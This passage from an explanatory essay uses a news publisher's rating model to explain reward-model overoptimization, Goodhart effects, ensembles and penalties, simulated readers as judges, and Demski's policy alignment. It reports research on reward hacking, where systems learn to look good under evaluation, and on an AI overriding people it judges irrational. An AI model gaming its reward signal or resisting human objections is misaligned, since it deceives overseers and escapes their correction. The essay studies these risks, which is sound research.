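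In the *extremal* kind, selection pushes plans into a region where the old relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Suppose subscribers' average rating of a month, on the scale from 1 to 5, depends on the share x of its articles that deal with crime:

3 + 2x − 4x²

In ordinary months x is never above 0.05, so the last term never exceeds 0.01, and a value model that learns the line 3 + 2x fits the ratings almost perfectly. An optimiser that follows this line will fill the month with crime. The model predicts a rating of 5 for that month, but subscribers give it 1. If the optimiser had stopped at a quarter, it would have found the best possible month, with a real rating of 3.25. More ratings of ordinary months would hardly help, because the last term barely affects them, so the publisher needs ratings of months with a lot of crime.

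The *causal* kind needs a different remedy. Informative answers tend to be long, so a value model may learn to reward length, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. To correct this, the publisher would need examples that differ only in length. Manheim and Garrabrant also include actions that change the relation itself, as when a wind farm slows the wind that its planners measured. This overlaps with the changed verdicts of the previous section. In the *adversarial* kind, someone with other goals exploits the measure. For example, a freelance writer might work out what the publisher's software rewards and write headlines to match.

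### A small average error can hide a large one

Test results usually come as averages, and an average gives little weight to rare plans. Suppose the months in the publisher's test come in three types:

| Type of month | Share of test | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced local news | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Recycled agency copy | 49% | 10% | 10% |
| Alarming crime coverage | 1% | 100% | 20% |

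The model is exactly right about 99 months in 100. Its average error is 0.8 percentage points, and it correctly ranks 98 per cent of random pairs of months of different types. The optimiser chooses the alarming month, which 20 per cent of subscribers approve, when it could have chosen one that 90 per cent approve, so its regret is 70 percentage points.

A low average error does give a guarantee, but a conditional one. If a plan makes up a share p of the test, its error contributes p times its size to the average error ε. No plan's error can therefore be larger than ε/p. Now let a be the plan the optimiser picks and b the best plan. Since a has at least as high a score as b, the true value of b can exceed that of a only by as much as the model overrated a and underrated b:

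regret ≤ error(a) + error(b) ≤ ε/p(a) + ε/p(b)

In the example, ε/p for the alarming month is 0.8/0.01 = 80 points, which is exactly its error. The factor 1/p is the density ratio, because an optimiser that always picks the alarming month makes it 100 times more likely than it was in the test. To be sure that the month's error was below 10 points, the publisher would need an average error below 0.1, or below 0.00001 if such months made up one in a million of the test plans. Test error limits regret when it is small compared with the share of the rarest plan the optimiser might pick. But unless the average error is zero, the model can still badly misjudge a disastrous plan that is rare enough in the test.

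All this assumes that the publisher knows ε. A sample of 200 random months would contain no alarming month about 13 per cent of the time, and the model would then appear perfect.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a value model's score as a blend of true acceptability and a spurious component. It shows that the spurious part can dominate the choice as optimisation becomes more aggressive, and gives an example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate although the score looked predictive. The three months behave this way. Let the optimiser choose each type with a probability proportional to

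share in the test × exp(score/λ)

where the score is the predicted approval as a fraction. This is the best policy for an optimiser that pays a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the test distribution. Lowering λ makes it more aggressive.

| Penalty λ | Share of alarming months | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 90% | 86% |
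| 0.02 | 75% | 97% | 38% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 20% |

Moderate optimisation gives readers a much better feed, but further optimisation gives them a much worse one. Predicted approval rises at every step, so the publisher cannot use it to decide where to stop. A simulated reader trained on the same ordinary months may well make the same mistake. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance unless they can describe mathematically how the measure departs from what they intended. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. For the feed, at least, the publisher can instead show real subscribers some of the months chosen at each value of λ, provided the alarming months are harmless to look at and easy to judge.

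### Means mistaken for ends

The model in the last example was badly wrong about one type of month, but sometimes a slight mistake is enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies value models that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them but care about her health. If her assistant wrongly infers that she loves them, it will cook more vegetables when it should have looked for healthier ice cream.

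Their main example has three states, illustrated here with a local story. On most days nothing much is happening at the council, and the subscriber's reward is 0. Each ordinary day there is a 1 in 100 chance that a planning dispute comes up. When one does, she reads a dull background article, for a reward of −1. The next day she can use what she learned to influence a decision, for a reward of 100, and then she returns to the ordinary days. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and brings her 99 points, or 0.97 a day.

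Because she knows where the background article leads, she rates it well, and the value model gives it +1 instead of −1. This error is 2 points on a scale that goes up to 100, and it affects fewer than one day in a hundred. But the optimiser can also keep her at the background stage and serve one such article after another. The model scores this at 1 point a day and the full cycle at 101/102, or about 0.99. The optimiser therefore never lets her reach the decision, and her true reward falls from 0.97 a day to −1, the lowest any policy can produce.

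Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion leads to the same result if the final reward is large enough and the wait between disputes is long enough. They also show that ordinary data can cause the confusion. If people judge short clips partly by what they expect to happen next, as in Knox and colleagues' driving example, a model fitted to the clips alone can treat expected future reward as present reward. The general theorem covers only this small example. For larger problems, Marklund and colleagues suggest two warning signs: good states that the system cannot visit often, and unrewarding but promising states where it can stay indefinitely.

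The same three researchers make a broader claim in a later paper. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable system that optimises a fixed value model of outcomes. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot whose control network has random settings will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit it. To do better than some safety threshold, they prove, the value model must contain at least

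(1/p) × D

bits of information about people's true values. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what optimising a random reward function would achieve.

How demanding this is depends on what counts as an outcome. If the threshold is 0.5, optimising a random reward function yields about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by treating an outcome as a complete record of future events. Specifying one safe record might take terabytes, and the designer would need to specify millions or billions because any one of them will probably be unattainable. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome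 reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting outcomes within a known group share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain about as large. That claim is the weakest part of their argument, since value models work only because people tend to judge similar plans similarly. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, even a very crude value model can improve on the starting point if the system optimises it only weakly.

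### Watching the curve turn down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of how far one can optimise a value model before the true objective suffers, using language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring people's preferences precisely enough would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller value models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90 per cent of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

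They optimised against the small models in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved the system by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio between the optimised system and the original one, taken over the optimised system's answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as its square root, the gold score followed two simple curves:

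best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the value model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the small model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n = 60,000.

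Larger value models and more comparisons raised the gold scores, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Among the systems being optimised, one with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues think α partly reflects regressional error, which on its own would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. They attribute the fall in the score, and most of β, to extremal error. They do not think their systems were capable of the adversarial kind, and warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and real people's judgements, so a system that followed the gold model perfectly could still produce results people dislike.

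These GPT-3 models are now obsolete, but later studies have found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a system directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well when GPT-4's choices between answers replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and value models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a formula that also includes the amount of preference data, and it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

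A publisher could use such a formula to judge how far it can rely on its ratings, but it would first have to fit the constants. In these experiments, that required a gold model that could score any answer at any time, and the publisher has only its subscribers to do the scoring.

The downturn can also be hard to notice from the outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that large models tend to fail by learning to look good under evaluation without meeting the underlying objective, rather than by collapsing completely.

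### Does a better test score mean a better policy?

A publisher choosing between several value models will probably take the one that does best on held-out ratings. Public benchmarks for reward models usually work similarly, counting how often a model picks the answer that people preferred in a fixed set of pairs. The three months above show why choosing this way can go wrong, since a model that ranked 98 per cent of pairs correctly led to the second-worst choice.

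The experimental evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues suspected that two value models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or training data. They found weak support for this across models of very different quality.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five value models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which determined the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. The models had similar held-out losses, and the small differences did not predict how the models would perform under optimisation. The model with the highest loss showed no downturn under best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did.

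The two results are compatible because held-out loss can separate a poor value model from a good one and still fail to rank several good ones, which differ in how they score answers that rarely appear in the test. Five models are a small sample, and a gold model again supplied the labels. Even so, a publisher that picks the best of five similar models by a narrow margin on held-out ratings has little reason to think it has picked the safest one to optimise.

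A more relevant test would optimise against each candidate value model and ask real subscribers about the resulting plans. This test costs more, and its result applies only to the optimiser and strength tested, so a model that passes at best-of-100 may still fail at best-of-10,000.

### Ensembles, penalties and fresh labels

Coste and colleagues tried to use those differences between models. If five models make different mistakes, a high score from all five is less likely to be wrong. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. To imitate inconsistent human raters, they repeated the experiments with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.

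With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. The two cautious combinations showed no downturn, but the plain average showed one with noisy labels, because a single model that badly overrates an answer can still pull the average up. Four or five models were enough to get most of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations reduced the downturn but did not remove it by themselves.

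The gold score was the measure of success throughout, but it too misses some flaws. Asked about the airport nearest to Seattle, a system trained against a single value model gave a long answer that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Systems trained against the two cautious combinations gave shorter answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70, so at least one was wrong.

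An ensemble can only catch mistakes that its members do not share. In the thousand-plan example, averaging five models with fully independent errors would raise the winner's expected true value from 2.3 to 3.0. If half of the error variance were common to all five, it would rise only to 2.6, however the publisher combined them. In the crime example, five models fitted to ordinary months would all learn nearly the same line and give an all-crime month a score of 5. Arbital makes a similar objection to any system that avoids plans it is uncertain about. A wide search will tend to find plans on which the system is confident and wrong, and a system cautious enough to rule them all out might never act.

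Penalties for leaving the tested distribution take fewer resources, and developers commonly use them. In the table of approval rates, a penalty of 0.1 kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. Results from real experiments are more mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the system moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Coste and colleagues found that a single value model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent the downturn, which reduced performance considerably. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and reduced performance hardly at all.

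Distance is also a crude measure of danger. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes move a system a long way without affecting either score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. The section on how much a pass should raise confidence covers the numerical guarantees a limited optimiser can give.

The most direct way to deal with the problem is to collect new labels. The publisher optimises a little, asks subscribers about the plans that now score highest, refits the value model and repeats. In the three-month example, one round would be enough. If the publisher showed 50 subscribers the alarming month, the model would predict 50 approvals, but only about ten subscribers would approve.

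Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels before each, the final gold score rises by

βd log k

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The gain applies only to the part of the loss that β describes, so the ordinary discount for noise remains. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The paper left the experiment to future work. Reddy and colleagues measured the results of ReQueST, which collects labels in a similar way, but they used software to supply the labels.

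In their 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues also favour updating the value model as the system acts, a case their impossibility result does not cover. They add that a designer can usually correct a particular failure once someone finds it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The publisher would therefore have to keep asking until the top-scoring plans were ones subscribers approved, and ask again whenever it gave the optimiser more plans to search.

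## How closely do simulated people match real ones?

Asking subscribers about the top-scoring plans after every round takes weeks, whereas a simulated reader can answer thousands of questions overnight. The publisher would like to put most questions to the simulated reader and ask subscribers only the rest. How many questions the simulated reader can take over depends on how well its answers match the subscribers' answers, which varies a great deal with the question.

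### Building a simulated reader

The easiest way to simulate a person is to describe one in a prompt. A researcher tells a language model to answer as a 43-year-old nurse in a small town, perhaps adds a paragraph about her life, and then asks for her verdict. Another method is to give the model evidence from a real person, such as an interview transcript or past survey answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls the result a digital twin, meant to answer new questions as that person would, and notes that no set of inputs fully captures someone.

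Neither method changes the model itself. *Fine-tuning* does, by continuing its training on records of what people chose. In *Cross-Centaur* (2026), each training example contains a participant's behaviour in one task and a description of a different task, and the model has to produce what the same participant did in the second. Training minimises

−Σ log p(choice given the first task, her behaviour in it, the second task and the transcript so far)

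The sum covers only her choices in the second task, so how well the model reproduces the rest of the transcript doesn't count. A publisher could use the same set-up to predict a subscriber's verdicts on whole months from her ratings of single articles, if it had some real verdicts on months to train on.

### Individuals, averages and effects

Suppose 70 of 100 subscribers would approve an ordinary month of news. A simulation that predicts approval for 70 of them, chosen at random, matches the approval rate exactly but gets only 58 individuals right on average. A simulation that predicts approval for everyone gets 70 individuals right but overstates the approval rate by 30 percentage points.

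A simulation can do well on both counts and still be wrong about what happens when the circumstances change. Say that real approval drops to 30 per cent when half the articles deal with crime:

| | Ordinary month | Crime-heavy month | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real subscribers | 70% | 30% | −40 points |
| Simulation A | 80% | 40% | −40 points |
| Simulation B | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

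If the publisher tested A and B on ordinary months, it would prefer B. But if a plan needs majority approval, A blocks the crime-heavy month and B lets it through. A's constant error does not affect how it ranks plans. This third kind of accuracy matters most here because an optimiser changes the circumstances in which people judge its plans.

### One person's verdict

Much of the current interest in individual simulation goes back to a 2024 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the commonly quoted accuracy of 85 per cent is relative to each person's own consistency. Participants answered the survey again two weeks later and did not always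 give the same answers. If someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers and the model matches 68 per cent of them, the score is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

Dividing by consistency makes sense, because we shouldn't expect a model to predict a person's passing moods, but it makes the headline figure higher than the raw agreement. Accounts of the experiment differ on how much the interview added. *Identity from the Outside* gives about 85 per cent with the interview and 70 with demographic facts alone, while *Synthetic Personalities* gives 83 and 74. *Synthetic Personalities* also reports only 66 per cent for economic games, in which participants made decisions instead of stating opinions.

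*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average accuracy of 0.748 for twins built from rich data about each person, but random answers scored 0.629. The twins therefore closed about a third of the gap between random and perfect accuracy. They were not significantly more accurate than simulations given only demographic facts. The extra data did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones. That correlation was modest, but it was positive for 157 of 164 outcomes. The twins also differed from one another less than the real people did.

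Judging a plan usually involves a trade-off between values. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 could predict people's choices in such trade-offs from interview transcripts. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as variants of the trolley problem.

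| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 0.400 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |

The interview produced no measurable gain, and the results rule out one larger than about three percentage points. To find out why, Su and colleagues had a second model audit the errors. In 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality. With the same transcripts, the model's success rate at identifying people's self-reported personality types rose from 33 to 54 per cent. Apparently, knowing that someone was cautious and kind did not let the model predict what she would choose when caution and kindness conflicted.

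The study included only 46 people, and its interviews covered general psychological themes. A publisher could ask subscribers about sample months of news, which might reveal more about how they decide.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, got better results on a narrower task. They were building software that learns from users' corrections of coding assistants, and used simulated users to supply the corrections. To check the simulation, they compared it with the real histories of five AI researchers at 790 points: 357 where the researcher had corrected the assistant and 433 comparable points where the researcher had not. The simulation objected at 95.3 per cent of the first group and stayed silent at 94.0 per cent of the second. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real corrections it caught with the share of its objections that matched real corrections, was 0.906.

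It was much worse at identifying the problem, recovering the researcher's preference in only 66.8 per cent of the corrections. In nearly three cases in ten, it predicted the objection but not the reason for it. A simulated subscriber might likewise reject a crime-heavy month as repetitive when the real subscriber finds it frightening. Both reject that month, but if the optimiser finds more varied crime stories, the simulation will approve a selection that she would still reject.

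The mix of cases also makes the simulation look more reliable than it is, because Zhou and colleagues chose nearly as many corrections as non-corrections. If a user objected at only one point in twenty, 1,000 points would contain 50 real objections. The simulation would catch about 48 of them but also raise about 57 false ones. A publisher could accept this in a safety check, but would have to reject or review many acceptable plans.

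Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent figures in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They fine-tuned a model, Chiron, to represent psychological traits, predict individuals and match population statistics together. The training and test data include 288,307 records of people and 1.4 million decisions. In the team's own evaluation, Chiron predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4 per cent more accurately than leading general-purpose models. This is a relative gain, so if a general-purpose model was right 40 per cent of the time, Chiron would be right at most about 51 per cent of the time.

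*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tests a confidence rule like Jain and colleagues' on twins of online survey workers. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the twins answered 51.1 per cent of the questions and sent the rest to the workers.

### What people think on average

Averaging simulated answers cancels out errors about individuals only if those errors go in different directions. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, about three times the shift in political views that X's algorithm caused in the field experiment. The difference between twins and humans was statistically significant for 105 of 164 outcomes.

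The closest study to a test of plans comes from product design. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on 29 tests in which organisations had asked users to choose between designs, mostly of websites and apps. The tests involved 2,073 people and 78 choices. The simulated users were given the same images and instructions as the real ones. They agreed on the favourite design in 53 per cent of the choices with GPT-4.1 and 65 per cent with GPT-5.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. When real users had a clear favourite, the simulated users tended to split more evenly between designs.

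All three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells tests with real users, so they have a commercial interest in this result. Both models are also old now. But the test is unusually close to what the publisher wants, because the real users judged specific designs that organisations were considering.

A publisher that only needs averages doesn't need to reproduce individuals. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generate a varied pool of fictional respondents, ask them survey questions, and weight their answers so that the combined results match published results for real people. No respondent needs to resemble a real person, and a penalty on the weights removes most of the pool.

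Wang and colleagues tested this method on 14 waves of a large American opinion survey. It cost about 80 cents per survey and had a mean squared error of 0.014 on questions they had held back. If that error is averaged over answer options, the predicted share of people choosing an option was typically off by about 12 percentage points. The held-back questions came from the same surveys as those used to set the weights. For the publisher, this is comparable to predicting verdicts on new but ordinary months, before the optimiser has changed anything.

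### What a change does

To test the third kind of accuracy, researchers can rerun published experiments with simulated participants and compare the results with the human ones already on record. Each experiment changes one circumstance and measures how people's behaviour differs. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, built a benchmark called HumanStudy-Bench from 12 studies of thinking, bargaining and social behaviour. They scored 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported. They tested ten language models in four versions: with no description of a participant, with an instruction to act as one, with demographic details added, and with a life story as well. Each combination of model and version produced 6,588 simulated participants.

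One score measures whether the human and simulated data lead to the same conclusion. If h is the probability that an effect exists given the human data, and a is the same probability given the simulated data, the score is

ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

When h = 0.95, it is 0.86 for a = 0.9 and 0.14 for a = 0.1. A fuller version separates positive and negative effects. The best combination averaged 0.589. A second score compares the sizes of the effects, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for a match no closer than unrelated numbers would give. The best result on this score was 0.292.

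When a human study found a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Even when the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. In one study, people preferred a sure option when the wording stressed gains and a gamble when it stressed losses, while the simulated participants often chose the sure option with either wording. In another, students believed that their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. The gap was 1.71 points among people and typically 0.63 in the simulations.

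Adding demographic details to the participants' descriptions raised the first score by only 0.034 on average. Adding life stories improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 11, with almost no average change. So a publisher that writes more detailed profiles could improve its predictions about one kind of plan while making them worse for another.

Liu and colleagues tested only descriptions, without interviews or fine-tuning, and many of their models were small and inexpensive. Other replications have gone better. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychological experiments and reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, but that the simulated effects were two to three times too large.

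Cohen and colleagues compared simulated and real people dealing with an AI system whose goals partly conflicted with theirs, a situation close to the publisher's. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o playing both sides, and had 290 people take part in the same five scenarios. In some scenarios a job candidate negotiated with an AI hiring manager, and in others the AI had a reason to hide information. The experimenters varied the AI's traits, including whether it sometimes revealed its reasoning.

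In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidate's personality had the strongest influence on the results. With real candidates, the AI's traits mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. In a scenario with an AI sales agent, the effect of showing the reasoning almost reversed between simulations and real people. It lowered ratings of truthfulness and knowledge gained in the simulations but raised them when real people took part. A language model produced those ratings, and its truthfulness ratings conflicted with those of the real participants, who found the agent less truthful when it showed its reasoning.

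The contrast is less clear than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues could set the personalities of simulated candidates but not those of real people, and only 25 of the 290 real people scored low on agreeableness. Having so few low scorers could by itself have made personality seem unimportant in real people. Their method also does not provide significance tests for individual effects. Still, a publisher has reason to worry that a simulated subscriber will follow her written profile too closely and react too little to what the feed does.

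Fine-tuning gives the most encouraging results. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. For entirely new studies, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better after fine-tuning than before. When the training data included some conditions of a study, predictions for its other conditions improved by 71 per cent. Ye and colleagues report that Chiron's errors in estimating the size of experimental effects were 82 to 94 per cent smaller than those of the comparison models.

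The 71 per cent figure suggests that the publisher should try to collect real verdicts under at least a few of the circumstances the optimiser may create, because verdicts under the others are then much easier to predict. This is practical for unusual plans, but much less so for changes in the subscribers themselves.

### Correcting the simulation with real verdicts

Even an inaccurate simulation can be useful if the publisher measures its errors. Suppose it approves 92 per cent of 10,000 plans. The publisher picks 200 of them at random and asks real people, who approve 80 per cent. On the same 200, the simulation approves 90 per cent, so it is 10 points too generous. *Rectification* subtracts that error from the full result:

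corrected rate = 92% + (80% − 90%) = 82%

The same sum can be written as 80% + (92% − 90%). The publisher starts from what people said about the 200 plans and adds 2 points because, judging by the simulation, this sample was slightly less popular than the full set.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 plans. What matters is how often the simulation and the people disagree on individual plans, even if the disagreements cancel out in the average. There are many ways to get the same 10-point gap:

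| Disagreements among the 200 plans | Corrected rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Simulation wrongly approves 20, wrongly rejects none | 82% ± 4.2 |
| Simulation wrongly approves 40, wrongly rejects 20 | 82% ± 7.5 |
| No simulation, only the 200 human verdicts | 80% ± 5.5 |

In the first case, the simulation makes the estimate more precise than the human verdicts alone. In the second, it matches people's verdicts on only 70 per cent of the plans, and the publisher would have got a better estimate by ignoring it. The simulation's accuracy on individual plans therefore matters even if the publisher only wants to know the overall rate. Simulating a million plans instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow either margin of error, because using only 10,000 would, on its own, give a margin of about half a percentage point.

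The correction is an average over plans like the 200, and the simulation's error may vary widely between kinds of plan. Say that a tenth of the plans are heavy on crime. The simulation is 5 points too generous on the others and 55 points too generous on these, which makes 10 points overall:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10

If the optimiser now chooses only crime-heavy plans and the simulation approves 92 per cent of them, the correction again gives 82 per cent, but real subscribers would approve 37 per cent. The publisher could correct for this shift by using only the crime-heavy plans in its sample, but there would be about 20 of them, and the margin of error would grow to around 22 points.

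Rectification can also correct an estimated effect, but it requires human verdicts under both circumstances. If 200 verdicts are split evenly between two kinds of month, the margin of error on the difference is roughly double that on a single rate estimated from all 200. If people's verdicts shifted, the publisher would have to collect new ones. A corrected rate of 82 per cent also doesn't identify which plans belong to the other 18 per cent. Christiano's proposed random consultations have the same limit when an operator uses them to estimate an error rate.

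### Is the model only repeating what people say about themselves?

One objection to Trott's proposal is that a model trained on text may predict the wrong thing. Some sceptics argue more specifically that, when asked what people would approve of, the model will repeat the usual account of human values, even if it has picked up elsewhere that people care about something different.

Several of the results above fit this claim. In Su and colleagues' dilemmas, a model given an hour of information about a person did no better than the most common answer. Kuric and colleagues found that simulated users justified their choices by praising generic qualities of the designs, while real users gave more detailed reasons. The result on gains and losses is perhaps the most telling. Psychologists have written about that bias for more than forty years, so the models' training data must include a great deal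 about it. Yet the simulated participants often made the consistent choice that textbooks recommend. A model can apparently learn a correct description of how people behave without using it when simulating a person.

But a model may know quite well how people usually answer, which is different from knowing the usual account of what they value. With no information about the participants, GPT-5 predicted their answers to the dilemmas about as accurately as a poll of the other 45 participants did. This could be enough for a publisher that wants to know how most subscribers would judge a familiar kind of month. Zhou and colleagues' simulation also went beyond the typical user, at least in predicting when five particular researchers would object. Fine-tuning weakens the argument directly, because it trains the model on people's choices instead of on writing about people. Kolluri and colleagues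 found gains even in studies the model had never seen, which would be hard to explain if it were only reciting.

The claim therefore seems roughly right for a model given only a description of a person and a question about values, but too strong for language models in general. The publisher can test its own simulation on cases where the two accounts disagree. For example, subscribers usually say they want balanced news, so the publisher could collect months of balanced news that they rejected and months of lopsided news that they approved. A simulation that only repeats the usual account will get nearly all of these cases wrong, however well it scores on the rest.

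## Can the judge tell what the plan will do?

If the simulated reader passes all these tests and predicts each subscriber's verdict exactly, it will also predict the verdicts a subscriber bases on factual mistakes. She judges a month of news from a list of articles and a short summary, and her verdict depends on the effects she expects that news to have.

One plan for October includes six articles that recommend bonds issued by a local builder. She approves it because the articles read well and she likes business news. The builder is insolvent, so readers who take the advice will lose their money. Another plan puts a notice on the front page every morning telling readers to boil their tap water. The water is still contaminated, but she believes that the water company dealt with the problem in September, so she finds the notice alarmist and rejects the plan.

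A perfect simulation of her approves the bonds and rejects the notice. She wants her neighbours to keep their savings and stay well, so her values are not at fault in either case. Her approval is therefore no evidence for a value model that scored the bonds highly, and her rejection is little evidence against one that scored the notice highly.

### Whose beliefs should decide?

A system could get the water notice right by combining her values with better information. Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues that this can differ from what she would want the system to do. He compares two systems that both have a person's values, U, exactly right. The first weighs each outcome s of an action a by its own probabilities:

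Σ P_system(s if a) × U(s)

The second uses the person's probabilities:

Σ P_person(s if the system does a when it has information e) × U(s)

In one of Demski's examples, the system expects a plan to have good consequences, people expect it to have bad ones, and there is no time to find out who is right. The water notice can stand in for the plan. Say that it is worth 10 points to the subscriber if the water is contaminated, because it prevents illness, and −5 if the water is clean, because it frightens people for nothing. The system puts the chance of contamination at 90 per cent, and she puts it at 10:

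System: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5

Subscriber: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

The first system prints the notice and the second does not. Demski thinks the second is right, because the first can resist people whenever it is confident that their objection is irrational. A simulated reader with a veto would also block the notice. In this town the veto makes people ill, but it would protect them if the system's 90 per cent figure came from a faulty sensor.

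A commenter objected that an AI with the winning lottery numbers should buy its owner the ticket, even if the owner would disapprove. Demski answered that the owner would want the AI to follow a policy of buying in such cases if she thought its lottery predictions were reliable, but not if she had good reason to think them unreliable. This is why the second formula includes the information e, so that the person judges what the system should do whenever it has information of that kind.

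The difference can reverse a verdict. Suppose the publisher's system relies on a laboratory test, and the subscriber believes that the test flags 95 per cent of contaminated samples and 5 per cent of clean ones. She starts with a 10 per cent estimate of contamination, so a flag raises it to about 68 per cent, and the notice is then worth 5.2 points to her. She would reject "print this notice" but endorse "print a notice whenever the test flags the water". The publisher should therefore show the simulated reader both the rule and the test's record.

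Explaining the evidence also has a risk. The same commenter pointed out that if an explanation can win her approval, the system is aligned to something it can manipulate. Another commenter would let the system use its own probabilities, but have it ask for clarification whenever the result diverged too far from what people would approve. That would suit the publisher quite well, because if the system predicted a no to a high-scoring plan, it would send the plan and the laboratory report to a real editor, who could check the report.

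More information does not always lead to a better choice either. Demski imagines a reliable predictor that puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take half the money, and $10 if it expects the AI to take everything. An AI that starts with a proof of what the predictor does sees no reason to leave half, so it takes everything and gets $10. Someone without the proof would prefer a policy of taking half, which earns $500. The commenter doubted that the case is coherent, because a proof of what the predictor does would also settle what the AI does.

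Demski gives another reason not to separate the subscriber's values from her beliefs, which is that her choices may not be enough to tell them apart. Her no to the notice fits a 10 per cent chance of contamination, with the notice worth 10 to her if there is contamination and −5 if there isn't. It fits a 50 per cent chance with values of 2 and −9 equally well, because each probability multiplied by its value gives the same number in both cases. Demski takes this point from Jeffrey and Bolker's work in decision theory, and it holds even for a perfectly rational person. To use her no as evidence about the value model, a publisher has to ask her separately how likely she thinks contamination is.

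### Hiding errors and paying to look good

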